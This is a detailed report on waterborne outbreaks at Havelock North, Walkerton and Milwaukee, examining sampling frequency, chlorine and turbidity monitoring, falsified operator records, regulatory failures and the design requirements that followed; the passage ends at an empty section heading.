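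The boil water notice came after most of the harm was done. The council took a routine tap sample on 11 August, and the laboratory reported *E. coli* on the morning of 12 August. The district health board noticed a surge in gastroenteritis that same morning. The council began chlorinating at about 5 p.m., and the notice went out at about 6.40 p.m. Gilpin, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into a large waterborne Campylobacter outbreak from a cross-sectional telephone survey*, estimated that the water was contaminated from 7 to 12 August and found that the number of people falling ill peaked on 11 August, the day before the notice.

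Estimates of how many people fell ill have grown. Doctors notified the authorities of 953 cases. Gilpin and colleagues analysed telephone interviews covering 473 residents and found that 35% of those who drank unboiled tap water developed diarrhoea, compared with 3% of those who did not. Scaled to the town's population and adjusted for age, these results suggest 5,540 cases. This number is approximate because people had to remember symptoms from several weeks earlier and one person usually answered for the household. It also leaves out commuters and visitors. Researchers later used genome sequencing to link cases elsewhere to the outbreak, and PHF Science's *It's all in the genomes* gives a total of up to 8,320 cases, including up to 2,230 among people who lived outside the town.

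The inquiry reported that 45 people were admitted to hospital and that the outbreak had possibly contributed to three deaths, all among people with other medical conditions. Gilpin and colleagues report four deaths, and *Clinical outcomes of campylobacteriosis* estimates 67 hospital admissions among 58 people.

### Eighteen years of warnings

The town had a similar outbreak in 1998, when at least 80 people caught campylobacteriosis after unusually heavy rain and tests found Campylobacter in the same two bores. A consultant, Stu Clark, suspected leaking cable seals and also doubted that the aquifer was confined. The council raised the walls of the chambers and installed alarms, but it did not investigate the aquifer systematically. By 2016, neither of the managers responsible for the supply knew about the outbreak, although health officials had repeatedly mentioned it in their reports to the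 council.

In 2002 a health officer complained to both councils about an insecure bore in a sheep paddock about 45 metres from bore 2. Neither council could produce any record of a reply. After the 2016 outbreak an investigator found at least 12 insecure bores in the area, any of which could have let surface water into the aquifer.

The network also failed *E. coli* tests in ten separate months between March 2007 and May 2016. Each time, the council attributed the result to a fault in the pipes, added chlorine, and generally stopped chlorinating after three clear daily tests, as the standards allowed. In 2014 a researcher compiling national statistics noticed that Havelock North had the highest failure rate of any large supply in the country. He asked the official who oversaw the supply whether she knew what was going on. She later raised the matter with a council employee, but nothing came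 of it.

In October 2015 the Hastings council found *E. coli* in bore 3, closed it and switched on bore 1 within hours. Bore 1 drew from the same aquifer, so the switch gave no protection if the aquifer was contaminated. Two months later the Regional Council, which was responsible for protecting groundwater, found high *E. coli* levels in a test bore 230 metres from bore 3. The Hastings council asked engineers to investigate both events, but they had not finished their report when the outbreak began.

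### A plan that nobody used

In its 2008 water safety plan, the council rated several routes of contamination as "unlikely" with "moderate" consequences. In 2015 it rated them as "possible" with "minor" consequences. On the common five-point scale, where unlikely is 2, possible is 3, minor is 2 and moderate is 3, both ratings multiply to 6, so the lower consequence rating cancelled out the higher likelihood the council had recognised. It also rated the presence of farm animals as "almost certain" but "insignificant". The plans had the right headings, but the inquiry found no sign that a proper assessment lay behind any of these ratings.

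The bore inspections were also poor. A consultant who had been in the job for nine months examined the seals of bores 1 and 2 by shining a torch through the manhole from 1.5 to 2 metres away. The firm's 2014 report did not mention those seals but called the bore heads "largely secure". The plan also referred to a protocol for dealing with contamination, but no such protocol existed when an assessor asked to see it in 2014.

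The assessors worked for the health system and were responsible for approving the plan and checking that the council followed it. The inquiry concluded that they had checked for formal compliance without testing the plan's assumptions. They asked for the same improvements year after year without insisting on them. The assessors replied that there were too few of them, that their powers were weak, and that the Ministry of Health supported their "consultative and cajoling" style. The inquiry's second report found complacency throughout the country's drinking water system, including among ministry officials.

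The Regional Council knew too little about the aquifer it was supposed to protect, and it barely communicated with the Hastings council. In 2013 both councils were dealing with a mushroom farm next to bore 3, one over unauthorised earthworks and the other over permits to spread effluent, and neither knew what the other was doing. After the outbreak the Regional Council prosecuted the Hastings council over the state of the bore heads. It reportedly spent NZ$450,000 on the prosecution, then withdrew the charges and issued two NZ$500 fines.

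The inquiry concluded that none of these failings directly caused the outbreak. That seems right in a narrow sense, because if the water came through the ground from the pond, perfect cable seals would not have kept it out. But without treatment, there was nothing to stop it after that.

Dosing software could not have helped, because the council was not dosing the water. Monitoring software might have helped a little. The inquiry suggested that the council could have measured turbidity at the source and taken extra samples after heavy rain. A program could also have switched the town to the Hastings bores, which did supply it from 25 August. Chlorination would have helped much more, because it would have killed the *Campylobacter*, and a falling chlorine residual might have given early warning. A model trained on the council's records might have repeated the staff's mistake of attributing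 positive samples to faults in the pipes.

### New Zealand's reform

The second report, in December 2017, made 51 recommendations. Hawke's Bay Today listed the main ones, including a dedicated regulator, treatment of all supplies, licensed operators, an end to the "secure" classification and a ban on new bore heads below ground. The minister responsible, David Parker, accepted that regulation and enforcement "have been poor" (Scoop's *Havelock North Inquiry*). Hastings District Council welcomed mandatory treatment because it would give the community certainty.

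Parliament created the regulator, Taumata Arowai, which took over from the Ministry of Health and its assessors. The Water Services Act 2021 requires suppliers to write a safety plan based on multiple barriers, and to keep a disinfectant residual in piped supplies unless the regulator grants an exemption. In 2025 Parliament eased the rules for very small shared supplies but left the main duties on town supplies in place.

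That change reflected the main objection to the reform, its cost. The case for treatment is fairly easy to make for a town. Consultants estimated that the Havelock North outbreak cost society about NZ$21 million, of which NZ$12.4 million fell on households, while the council budgeted NZ$12 million for upgrading its water supply in 2017–18. A supply serving a dozen houses has to divide the price of an ultraviolet unit and its maintenance among far fewer people. Yet the second report also found that the suppliers most likely to provide unsafe water tend to be small.

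Others object to chlorine itself, mainly because of its taste and by-products. This opposition has centred on Christchurch, where people had long drunk untreated groundwater. Supporters of unchlorinated water can point to the Netherlands, where utilities distribute water without a residual, but only after thorough treatment and through well-maintained pipes. Clark warned in 1998 that an unchlorinated network needs stricter hygiene and more monitoring. The inquiry added that, of five defences against dirty water entering the mains, only a residual reduces the harm once the water has got in.

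Chlorine alone is not enough either. *Drinking water quality and enteric disease* reports that *Cryptosporidium* caused an outbreak of 94 cases in Queenstown in 2023, seven years after the Havelock North outbreak.

Other countries have also allowed untreated groundwater. *A large waterborne outbreak of campylobacteriosis in Norway* describes national rules that required two independent barriers but could exempt well-protected groundwater from treatment. Contaminated groundwater caused 24 of Norway's 72 waterborne outbreaks between 1988 and 2002. In Nebraska in 2017, runoff from a faulty system for spreading livestock wastewater collected near two of a town's four untreated wells. *Campylobacteriosis Outbreak Associated with Contaminated Municipal Water Supply* (Pedati, Koirala and colleagues, 2019) describes the investigation of 39 cases. Another Nebraska outbreak in 2021, with 64 cases,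 also came from untreated municipal water (*Campylobacteriosis Outbreak Linked to Municipal Water, Nebraska, USA, 2021*).

### Whether plans make water safer

The best-known evidence for water safety plans comes from Iceland, one of the first countries to require them. María Gunnarsdóttir and her colleagues found that water samples failed less often, and fewer people went to the doctor with diarrhoea, after utilities adopted the plans than before. Karen Setty and her colleagues studied large utilities in France and Spain, using a comparison area to allow for changes in illness unrelated to the water. Water quality generally stayed the same or improved, but they found no fall in gastroenteritis in most of the places where they looked for one.

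Neither study assigned plans to utilities at random, so better-run utilities may have adopted them earlier or more seriously. The French and Spanish result would also be expected if the plants were already good, because a plan can prevent little illness where the water causes little. Overall, the evidence suggests that a plan can improve a utility's routine work, but there is much less evidence on whether it prevents rare disasters, because detecting that effect would take far more data.

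The usual criticism of water safety plans is that they become paperwork, and Hastings is a clear example. Other suppliers neglected their plans too, and in 2015–16 New Zealand suppliers serving 159,000 people had let theirs lapse. The inquiry called for a "living" plan that staff use every day, but an inspector needs a more definite test. In an automated plant, one test is to trigger each critical limit deliberately and check whether the planned action follows. The 2008 Hastings plan stated that alarms would prevent the pumps from running if a bore chamber flooded. This was untrue for the Brookvale Road bores, and the council could have discovered that by filling a chamber with clean water.

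## Choosing what to measure and how often: the Walkerton outbreak

A critical limit protects nobody if staff compare it with false readings. In May 2000, the water in Walkerton, an Ontario town of 4,800 people, had to have a chlorine residual of at least 0.5 mg/L after 15 minutes of contact. Staff recorded a residual at or above that level nearly every day, but they had invented most of the numbers. When manure contaminated one of the town's wells, the first genuine evidence about the water came too late, from a laboratory. Seven people died and more than 2,300 fell ill.

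### What a weekly sample can catch

Suppose staff sample for bacteria every Monday morning, and contamination enters the supply at a random time and lasts three days. The chance that a sample falls within those three days is 3 in 7, or 43%, so weekly sampling misses more than half of such events.

The sample then has to reach the laboratory, the bacteria need at least 24 hours to grow, and someone has to report the result. At Walkerton, staff took samples on a Monday, and the laboratory received them on Tuesday and telephoned on Wednesday. With a two-day delay, the result arrives while contaminated water is still flowing only if staff took the sample on the first of the three days, a 1 in 7 (14%) chance.

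| Method | Chance of a reading during the three days | Average time from the start of contamination to the answer, when there is a reading |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory sample once a week | 43% | 3.5 days |
| Laboratory sample every Monday, Wednesday and Friday | 100% | 3.2 days |
| Laboratory sample every day | 100% | 2.5 days |
| Hand-held chlorine reading every day | 100% | 12 hours |
| Continuous chlorine analyser | 100% | Minutes |

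These figures assume that the laboratory takes two days even at weekends and that tests never miss contamination. Even with daily laboratory samples, results arrive, on average, after five-sixths of the contaminated water has been distributed.

Tests sometimes miss contamination. If water contains an average of one *E. coli* per 100 millilitres, scattered at random, a 100-millilitre sample has a 37% chance of containing none. At an average of one per litre, the chance is 90%. The Walkerton Inquiry added that microbes usually appear intermittently, in low numbers and unevenly, so a single negative sample is weak evidence that the water is safe.

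Taking more samples on the same day does little to detect contamination sooner. Ontario's guidelines called for eight samples a month from the pipe network plus one for every 1,000 residents, or 13 for Walkerton. Staff took eight or nine, all on the first working day of the week. Taking all 13 on those days would have covered more of the town, but still only four or five days a month. Spreading them out to about three a week, for example on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, would have left no gap longer than three days.

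Ed Geldreich, one of two American experts who visited small Ontario suppliers for the inquiry, found several that had reported no coliforms (the broad group of bacteria that includes *E. coli*) for three to five years. Tests of a normal system find a few each year. He thought the clean records might come from always sampling on the same weekday at the same taps. The inquiry recommended sampling when conditions are hardest for the system, such as after heavy rain or during spring floods. Monitoring software can prompt staff to take extra samples when a rain gauge records heavy rain or a river rises.

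### What the instruments cannot show

Continuous instruments give results much faster, but they provide only indirect evidence about microbes. A residual reading depends on whether the analyser measures free or total chlorine. Chlorine that has combined with ammonia counts towards the total but kills bacteria more slowly than free chlorine. Manure contains ammonia, so an analyser that measures total chlorine may overstate the protection just when manure reaches the water. The reading also depends on the analyser's position, because a reading taken a minute after the chlorine is added will be higher than one taken 15 minutes later, when substances in the water have used up some of it.

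Particles can also make a chlorine reading misleading, because bacteria inside them can survive in water that still has a good residual. This is why the inquiry wanted turbidity monitors alongside chlorine monitors. But turbidity is also an indirect measure. The instrument cannot distinguish clay from bacteria, and water with a few hundred *E. coli* per 100 millilitres can look perfectly clear. Walkerton's staff often drank the untreated well water because it looked clean and clear and they preferred its taste.

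Changes in turbidity can be more informative than any one reading. In the first tests at Walkerton's Well 5, in 1978 and 1979, turbidity ranged from 0.10 to 0.54 units. In the next set it ranged from 0.15 to 3.5, against a provincial maximum of 1.0. According to the Walkerton Inquiry's *The Physical Causes of the Contamination*, turbidity in a secure groundwater source should not fluctuate like that, because soil and rock normally filter the water for years.

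Laboratory samples are still needed to check the online instruments. A positive *E. coli* result while the chlorine analyser reads 0.8 mg/L can reveal that the analyser is faulty. Tap samples can also detect contamination that entered the pipes after the last instrument. Laboratories make mistakes too, and false positives may have contributed to Sydney's alarms in 1998, but their results are still useful as an independent check.

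### Walkerton, 8 to 23 May 2000

Wells 5, 6 and 7 supplied Walkerton. The Public Utilities Commission (PUC) ran the town's water and electricity, with Stan Koebel as general manager and his brother Frank as foreman. Ontario appointed a judge, Dennis O'Connor, to lead a public inquiry, which heard 114 witnesses. In *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry* (2002), O'Connor concluded that residents first drank contaminated water on or shortly after Friday 12 May.

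Between 8 and 12 May about 134 mm of rain fell, a five-day total expected in May about once in 60 years. About 60 mm of it fell between 6 p.m. and midnight on Friday 12 May. Well 5 provided roughly 70% of the town's recorded supply from 10 to 15 May. Its pump stopped late on Friday evening, started again at 2.15 p.m. on Saturday and then ran continuously until 1.15 p.m. on Monday.

On Saturday 13 May, Frank Koebel made the daily check of Well 5. The main purpose of the check was to measure the chlorine residual, but he did not measure it and wrote a false figure on the daily operating sheet. He did the same on Sunday. On Monday, an employee whom the inquiry could not identify also failed to take the reading.

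Stan Koebel returned to work that Monday after more than a week away. He started Well 7 at 6.15 a.m. and soon learned that nobody had installed its new chlorinator, so the well was pumping untreated water into the town. He left it running until Friday.

The same morning, an unlicensed employee, Allan Buckle, filled three sample bottles labelled "Well 7 raw", "Well 7 treated" and "125 Durham Street". O'Connor concluded that Buckle had most likely filled all three at the PUC's workshop, just down the pipe from Well 5. The "treated" bottle contained 200 *E. coli* per 100 millilitres, while the "raw" bottle contained none. Experts could not explain how treatment would add bacteria. Buckle may have filled the "raw" bottle first, with old water that had sat in the workshop's pipe since before the storm. Anyone who trusted the labels would have looked for the fault at Well 7, which was not contaminated.

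The laboratory, A&L Canada, telephoned Koebel on Wednesday 17 May and then faxed the results. Three of the town's four samples had failed, along with all three from a construction site that used town water. The laboratory told neither the environment ministry nor the local health unit.

On Thursday two children were in hospital with bloody diarrhoea and residents were phoning to ask about the water. A PUC employee who had spoken to Koebel told callers it was safe. On Friday the health unit asked Koebel about the water twice, and both times he said it was all right, without mentioning the failed samples or the missing chlorinator. That evening he began flushing the mains and adding extra chlorine, and continued through the weekend.

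On Saturday Koebel told the health unit that the chlorine residual was 0.1 to 0.4 mg/L in the mains and 0.73 mg/L at the wellhead, which partly reassured its staff. The readings may have been accurate, but he took them after raising the chlorine dose, so they could not show what the residual had been the previous weekend. Another PUC employee, Robert McKay, anonymously called the ministry's emergency centre about failed samples. When the centre rang Koebel, he led its staff to believe that only samples from the construction site had failed.

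On Sunday 21 May a hospital laboratory confirmed *E. coli* O157:H7, a strain that can cause kidney failure, in a sick child. The health unit issued a boil water notice at 1.30 p.m., nine days after the storm and four days after Koebel had received the results. The first patient died the next day. Ministry staff then asked Koebel for documents, and those he gave them included the failed test results. On Tuesday he handed over an operating sheet for Well 7 that Frank had rewritten at his request to hide the missing chlorinator.

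O'Connor believed that Koebel had not meant to harm anyone. Koebel did not know that *E. coli* could kill. He expected the extra chlorine to clean the system before anyone found out about Well 7, but the bacteria had come through Well 5.

### How the manure used up the chlorine

Well 5 drew all its water from fractured limestone between about 5 and 8 metres down, under only 2.5 metres of soil. On 22 April a farmer, following accepted practice, had spread manure on a field that came within 81 metres of the well. *E. coli* can survive in such soil for months. After the outbreak, engineers poured salt and dye into a spring beside the well and detected both in the well water within 77 minutes. The spring was probably not how contamination reached the well in May, because it was flowing outwards too strongly, but the test showed how quickly surface water could reach the pump. The genetic evidence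 is stronger, as 94% of 174 confirmed human infections with *E. coli* O157:H7 matched strains from that farm's cattle and manure.

The chlorine residual at Well 5 was low even on ordinary days. Ministry inspectors measured residuals at the town's wells nine times between 1991 and 1998 and got between 0.12 and 0.40 mg/L, averaging 0.27. If, for illustration, the clean well water used up 0.2 mg/L of chlorine, the staff's dose would have been about 0.47 mg/L, and the correct dose 0.7. If manure raised the demand to 1.5 mg/L, neither dose would leave any residual. Keeping the required residual of 0.5 mg/L would then take a dose of 2.0 mg/L, more than four times the staff's.

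| | Demand on an ordinary day | Residual on an ordinary day | Demand with manure | Residual with manure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff's dose, 0.47 mg/L | 0.2 | 0.27 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Correct dose for an ordinary day, 0.7 mg/L | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Dose raised to hold the residual, 2.0 mg/L | – | – | 1.5 | 0.5 |

O'Connor concluded that a chlorine residual of 0.5 mg/L would have killed far more than 99% of the bacteria, which for practical purposes would have prevented the outbreak. He also thought the contamination was probably heavy enough to overwhelm a dose that normally left that residual. These findings are consistent because the 0.5 mg/L is the chlorine remaining in the water, which a fixed dose cannot guarantee. Flow-proportional dosing would have failed in the same way. A feedback controller could have raised the dose, but only as far as its pump and configured limits allowed. Beyond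 that, the safe action was to stop the well.

Nobody measured the chlorine residual at the critical time, so O'Connor had to infer that it had run out. The inference is strong because chlorine kills these bacteria easily, yet they survived the journey through the pipes to people's homes. The turbidity data were inconclusive, so he could not completely rule out that particles had shielded the bacteria, but he considered this most unlikely.

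### What would have prevented the outbreak, and what would have reduced it

O'Connor reached separate conclusions about continuous monitors and daily readings, and he put numbers on the effect of an earlier warning.

| Measure | O'Connor's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Continuous chlorine and turbidity monitors at Well 5 | Would have prevented the outbreak |
| Chlorine readings by hand every day | Would very probably have reduced it significantly, but not prevented it |
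| Boil water notice on 18 May | 400 to 500 fewer illnesses, possibly one fewer death |
| Boil water notice on 19 May | At least 300 to 400 fewer illnesses, probably no fewer deaths |

Daily checks and continuous monitoring differ in how long contamination can go unnoticed. Well 5 could pump about 74 cubic metres an hour, so in the 47 hours between its restart on Saturday and its shutdown on Monday it could send out about 3,500 cubic metres. A person who checks once a day may arrive hours after the contamination does, when people have already drunk the water. If an analyser sits after the 15 minutes of contact but before the first house, and stops the pump when the chlorine residual falls, almost none of the contaminated water reaches anyone.

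O'Connor's conclusion that monitors would have prevented the outbreak rests on a stated assumption. He assumed that the ministry would have insisted on an alarm and, in all probability, an automatic shut-off, because the well was not staffed round the clock and the town had other wells. The government argued that the Koebels alone were responsible, and a sceptic might add that men who ran Well 7 for days without chlorine would have ignored an alarm or restarted the pump. O'Connor disagreed. He thought that properly trained operators would have responded, and that if the ministry had doubted them, it could have required a fail-safe device at minimal extra cost. His conclusion is convincing for a monitor that stops the pump but less certain for one that only sounds an alarm. In 2021, Irish plants that had monitors still supplied improperly treated water.

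The other wells were also a weaker backup than they appeared. Well 7 had no chlorinator, although a new one had been in storage since December 1998, and a power failure disrupted Well 6 that weekend. The town could store at most two days' water. If a monitor had stopped Well 5 on Saturday, staff would probably have had to choose between untreated water from Well 7 and a shortage. Well 7's water turned out to be clean, but they could not have known that. A designer who adds an automatic shut-off therefore has to check regularly that the backup source has working treatment.

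### Twenty years of invented readings

The Walkerton Inquiry's *The Role of the Public Utilities Commission Operators* describes how staff produced the false records. They measured the chlorine residual about once a week and usually wrote 0.5 or 0.75 mg/L for the other days. At two of the wells, they often read a gauge on the chlorinator and converted its position into a residual. The gauge showed how much chlorine was going into the water but not how much the water had used up, so it would have looked normal even with manure in the well. Software that calculates a residual from the speed of the chlorine pump has the same flaw.

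The first inspector to visit could have stopped the staff from recording false chlorine residuals. In 1979 he measured 0.3 mg/L at Well 5 and noted that the staff had recorded 0.5. By 1999 nearly every entry was false. In his annual report for 1998, Stan Koebel averaged the invented numbers and reported a residual of 0.60 to the ministry.

A program could have spotted the repetition, since a real residual does not stay at 0.75 for a month. But a plausibility check is easy to defeat. A few days before the 1998 inspection, Koebel replaced a dash on the sheet with 0.4, a figure that looked more like a real measurement than the usual ones. He explained that Buckle had probably taken the readings and forgotten to write them down.

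The staff also mislabelled their samples, filling bottles at a well or the workshop and writing an address in town on the label. Buckle testified that 99.9% of the bottles he marked with one address had come from Well 7. When asked why, Stan Koebel answered "complacency", and Frank said he "didn't need the aggravation".

Both brothers had joined the PUC as teenagers, and the province had licensed them on the basis of experience, without a course or examination. Stan did not know what *E. coli* was. Neither had read the ministry's bulletin on chlorination. The law required 40 hours of training a year, but Stan counted 16 hours for a marketing course and 6 for accompanying an inspector on a two-hour visit. The PUC had money for training and had never refused a request for it. The brothers believed that the well water was safe without treatment and heard residents complain about the taste of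 chlorine, so they saw no reason to add more.

These habits also matter to anyone planning to train software on a plant's history. A model trained on Walkerton's logs would learn that the residual hardly varies with rain, season or flow. Its predictions would match the records closely but be worthless, and testing it on other years from the same logs would not reveal the problem.

### Why nobody outside stopped it

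The PUC's elected commissioners spent most of their meetings on finance and electricity. In May 1998 they received an inspection report of *E. coli* in a significant number of treated samples and a chlorine residual that was too low. They did not know what *E. coli* or a chlorine residual was. They asked Koebel no questions, accepted his word that he would fix the problems and never checked. O'Connor thought that they could have hired a consultant and that Koebel might have changed his ways if they had acted, though he was not sure of the latter.

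The environment ministry knew more and had more power. It approved Well 5 in 1979 without any operating conditions, although a 72-hour pumping test had found faecal bacteria in the water. In 1994 it began to require continuous chlorine monitoring, and frequent or continuous turbidity readings, for groundwater that surface water could reach quickly. But it did not search its files for existing wells of this kind, and O'Connor found that the files already contained enough evidence to classify Well 5 as one. Koebel put CA$6,000 in the 1997 budget for a chlorine monitor, but he meant it for Well 7, the safest of the three, and never bought it.

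Ministry inspectors visited in 1991, 1995 and 1998, always with notice. The ministry had not instructed them to check whether the source was secure or to examine the operating records thoroughly, so they treated Well 5 as secure and missed the invented readings. After the 1998 visit the ministry threatened Koebel with a binding order. When he promised to improve, it wrote to thank him for his cooperation. Two years and three months later, when the outbreak began, it had not scheduled another visit. Budget cuts had removed more than 750 of its staff, over 30%. O'Connor concluded that the cuts made the ministry less likely to find the problems.

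In 1996 the province also stopped testing water for municipalities, and most of them turned to private laboratories. A guideline asked laboratories to report bad results to the ministry, which would tell the local medical officer of health. The guideline had no legal force, and A&L did not know it existed. Koebel testified that he had thought reporting was the laboratory's job. In 1997 the health minister had asked the environment minister to close this gap, but the environment minister declined to propose legislation. Ontario made direct reporting compulsory only after the outbreak. O'Connor found that if this rule had been in place, the boil water notice would have gone out by 19 May at the latest.

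The government's argument that Koebel was solely to blame therefore fails, even though he lied. The health unit depended on his word only because no instrument or laboratory reported to it directly.

### Readings that staff cannot invent

In Recommendation 36 of its second report, the Walkerton Inquiry called for every municipal plant in Ontario to monitor turbidity, residual and pressure continuously, with alarms and, where needed, automatic shut-off. It said the alarms should signal at once when a reading breaks a legal limit, and that the supplier should also measure the residual continuously or frequently in the pipe network. The first report had asked for continuous monitors only at wells open to surface water or serving towns above a certain size. The inquiry reported that the government was already requiring monitors at some 205 wells by the end of 2002.

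A continuous turbidity monitor at Walkerton would have cost about CA$8,000, so money was not a serious obstacle. The ministry's difficulty was knowing which wells needed one. According to *Part One Recommendations*, an official list of the province's progress, the ministry had criteria for identifying vulnerable groundwater before the first report came out.

The recommendation covers what to measure, but the designer still has to decide who can change the record. At Walkerton, the electronic control system logged when each pump ran, and these logs showed that the sheet for Well 7 had been rewritten. According to the sheet, no well operated from 3 to 9 May, which was impossible in a town with two days' storage. The electronic record was also incomplete and lacked much of the data for Well 6. Each of these failures suggests a requirement for an automated plant.

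| What happened at Walkerton | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Staff wrote down residuals they had not measured | The analyser writes directly to a log that nobody can edit; staff add comments separately |
| Staff estimated the residual from the chlorine feed | The system labels calculated values as estimates and never uses them to fill gaps in the measurements |
| Staff labelled bottles with false locations | Staff scan a code fixed at each tap, which records the place and time |
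| The log lost data, partly through a power failure | Instruments have backup power, and missing data raises an alarm |
| The laboratory told only the manager | The laboratory sends bad results to the plant, the regulator and the health unit at the same time |
| The health unit heard only the latest readings, from the manager | The health unit can see the past weeks' readings without asking the plant |

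The same rules should apply to the software. A controller that sets the chlorine dose should not be able to alter the residual log, and a data-cleaning program should not replace a missing reading with a typical one, which is what Frank Koebel did on 13 May. Someone could still cheat by putting the probe in a bucket of clean water, so inspectors should arrive unannounced and check the probe's reading against their own chlorine meter.

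Sending the readings outside the plant helps only if the person who receives them has a duty to act. Between 1995 and 1998 the health unit received many reports of bad samples from Walkerton, and its local inspector usually phoned the PUC to ask for new samples. He read and filed the damning 1998 inspection report, assuming that the ministry would deal with it. He had no written instructions for handling such a report, so O'Connor did not blame him. Anyone who receives an automated plant's data needs written instructions in advance on which readings require a call to the plant, how long to wait for an answer and who can order the well to close.

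## Setting the coagulant dose when the source water changes: Milwaukee and Pembury

A wrong coagulant dose may take hours to show in the filtered water, whereas a chlorine analyser can reveal a wrong chlorine dose within minutes. Staff failed to get coagulation right in time in Milwaukee, Wisconsin, in 1993 and at Pembury in Kent, England, in 2025. Residents of Milwaukee caught *Cryptosporidium*, and Pembury's customers lost their water supply for up to two weeks.

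### Why corrections come late

Staff who set the dose by jar test have to watch the water's chemistry as well as its cloudiness. Alum makes water more acidic, and each 10 mg/L of it uses up about 5 mg/L of alkalinity, the dissolved minerals that keep pH steady. Aluminium forms flocs best at a pH of roughly 6 to 7. Outside that range, more of it stays dissolved, and dissolved aluminium does little to clump particles and can pass through the filters. A dose that worked last month can therefore fail in water that looks the same but has a different pH or alkalinity. Polyaluminium chloride lowers the pH less than alum because the manufacturer has already neutralised part of its acid.

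Suppose a plant doses coagulant at 20 mg/L, and water takes four hours to travel from the dosing point to the filter outlet. At 1 a.m. the river water changes and needs 30 mg/L. The first badly treated water leaves the filters at 5 a.m. Once staff notice a problem, they need an hour to run a jar test and change the dose.

| What staff rely on | They notice at | They correct the dose at | Badly treated water leaves the filters for |
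|---|---|---|---|
| Turbidity samples at midnight, 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. | 8 a.m. | 9 a.m. | 8 hours |
| Continuous turbidity meter after the filters | 5 a.m. | 6 a.m. | 5 hours |
| Streaming current monitor just after the dosing point | 1.10 a.m. | 2.10 a.m. | 70 minutes |

Even with a perfect turbidity meter, the plant already contains five hours of bad water when the meter first reacts. The only way to keep that water from the town is to stop the filters or send their output to waste.

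Suppose software replaces the jar test and adds 2 mg/L every hour for as long as the filtered water is cloudy. It starts at 5 a.m. and reaches the correct 30 mg/L at 9 a.m., but that water does not reach the meter until 1 p.m. By then the software has made three more increases, and the dose is 36 mg/L. If that is enough to reverse the charge on the particles, turbidity rises again and the software adds still more, because it uses only turbidity, and high turbidity can result from either too little coagulant or too much.

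If the software waited four hours after each increase to see its effect, it would reach 30 mg/L at 9 p.m., and bad water would leave the filters for 20 hours. Larger steps would shorten this period but bring back the risk of overshooting. Engineers therefore prefer to predict the dose from raw water measurements (feedforward control) and use filtered turbidity only for small, slow corrections. Learned dose models are mostly used for this prediction, so their value depends on how accurate they are when the water is unusual.

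### Milwaukee, March and April 1993

Milwaukee took its water from Lake Michigan through a northern and a southern plant. In September 1992 both switched from alum to polyaluminium chloride, because the utility feared that alum's lower pH would dissolve lead and copper from old pipes. Three of the outbreak's investigators described what followed in the National Academies' *Lessons from Waterborne Disease Outbreaks*. That winter's deep snow melted quickly while the ground was still frozen, and rainfall between 21 March and 20 April beat the 1929 record by 30%. Storm water and sewage that had bypassed full treatment flowed into the harbour, and unusual northeasterly winds probably pushed it towards the southern plant's intake.

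| Date | Highest turbidity of the southern plant's treated water (NTU) |
|---|---|
| January 1983 to January 1993 | Never above 0.4 |
| February to 17 March 1993 | Never above 0.25 |
| 18 March | 0.35 |
| 23 March to 1 April | At least 0.45 every day |
| 28 and 30 March | 1.7 |
| 5 April | 1.5 |

Staff adjusted the dose of polyaluminium chloride, but the two highest turbidity peaks still followed. They had little experience of dosing the new chemical when turbidity rose. Marsh (2023) adds in an engineering summary of the incident, *Public Water Supply Contamination*, that the lake water was changing quickly and that samples took a long time to reflect a new dose. Turbidity had fallen markedly by 1 April, but the plant went back to alum on 2 April. Three days later turbidity reached 1.5 NTU. The investigators did not establish whether the second change of chemical caused that peak, but staff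 did have to find the right dose again after it.

The plant had instruments that could have helped. According to the investigators' 1994 paper, quoted by Haycock, staff were not using the streaming current monitor because it had been installed incorrectly. The continuous turbidity monitors were not running either, and staff measured turbidity every eight hours, the minimum the authorities required. The investigators found no mechanical breakdown in the filters or flocculation paddles.

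The water also met the legal standards throughout. According to Milwaukee Water Works' *Water Quality Assurances in Milwaukee*, the limit for treated water in 1993 was 5.0 NTU, nearly three times the worst reading. Tests for coliforms were negative. Officials mostly saw turbidity as a matter of appearance. The plant had no reason under the rules to stop.

The utility could have set a much better limit from its own records. The treated water had not exceeded 0.4 NTU in ten years, so an alarm at that level would not have sounded in that time, but it would have sounded by 23 March. After the outbreak, the utility put a continuous turbidity monitor on every filter, with an alarm and an automatic shutdown above 0.3 NTU. The water reached 0.35 NTU on 18 March, so the same shutdown might have acted five days earlier. Closing the southern plant was practical because the northern one could supply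 the whole area.

A turbidity alarm might still have missed some of the contamination. More people than expected fell ill before 23 March, so the investigators suspected that the parasite had got through before the turbidity rose. They also cited an English outbreak in which filtered water had stayed below 0.5 NTU. *Dose-response relationships for environmentally mediated infectious disease transmission models* describes turbidity as a poor guide to pathogens in general, but a much better one when the same event raises both. That probably applies to most of the Milwaukee outbreak.

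### Two weeks without a warning

The first warning came from outside the utility. On Monday 5 April the city's health department heard that unusual numbers of people were missing school and work with diarrhoea. Pharmacies were running out of medicine to treat it. One hospital had tested more than 200 patients for bacteria over the weekend, found none, and run out of the material for growing cultures.

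The head of the health department's laboratory asked the utility for its data and noticed the turbidity peaks. They reminded him of a 1987 *Cryptosporidium* outbreak in Carrollton, Georgia, so he had some of the negative stool samples tested again, this time for parasites. Laboratories had found *Cryptosporidium* in eight adults by the afternoon of 7 April, and the mayor issued a boil water notice that evening. Doctors had rarely ordered the test. Laboratories had run only 42 between 1 March and 6 April, nearly all for patients with HIV, and about a third were positive. They ran more than 1,000 in the next week.

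The investigators worked out when the water was dangerous by tracing 94 people who fell ill after visiting the area for less than two days. They had arrived between 24 March and 5 April, and half became ill within seven days. The notice came two days after the last of these visits. An outbreak that officials detect through illness will usually be well advanced, because the parasite takes about a week to cause symptoms.

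Two other pieces of evidence pointed to the southern plant. Diarrhoea rose sharply in nursing homes in the south, except one with its own well, and did not rise in homes supplied from the north. Stool samples from residents with diarrhoea contained the parasite in 35 of 69 cases in the south and none of 12 in the north. An ice manufacturer in the south had kept some flawed blocks, and those made on 25 March contained 13 oocysts per 100 litres, probably an underestimate because freezing destroys some. The investigators' later account gives 7 April as the date the plant closed, but the abstract of their original paper, *A massive outbreak in Milwaukee of cryptosporidium infection* (1994), gives 9 April.

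### How many people fell ill

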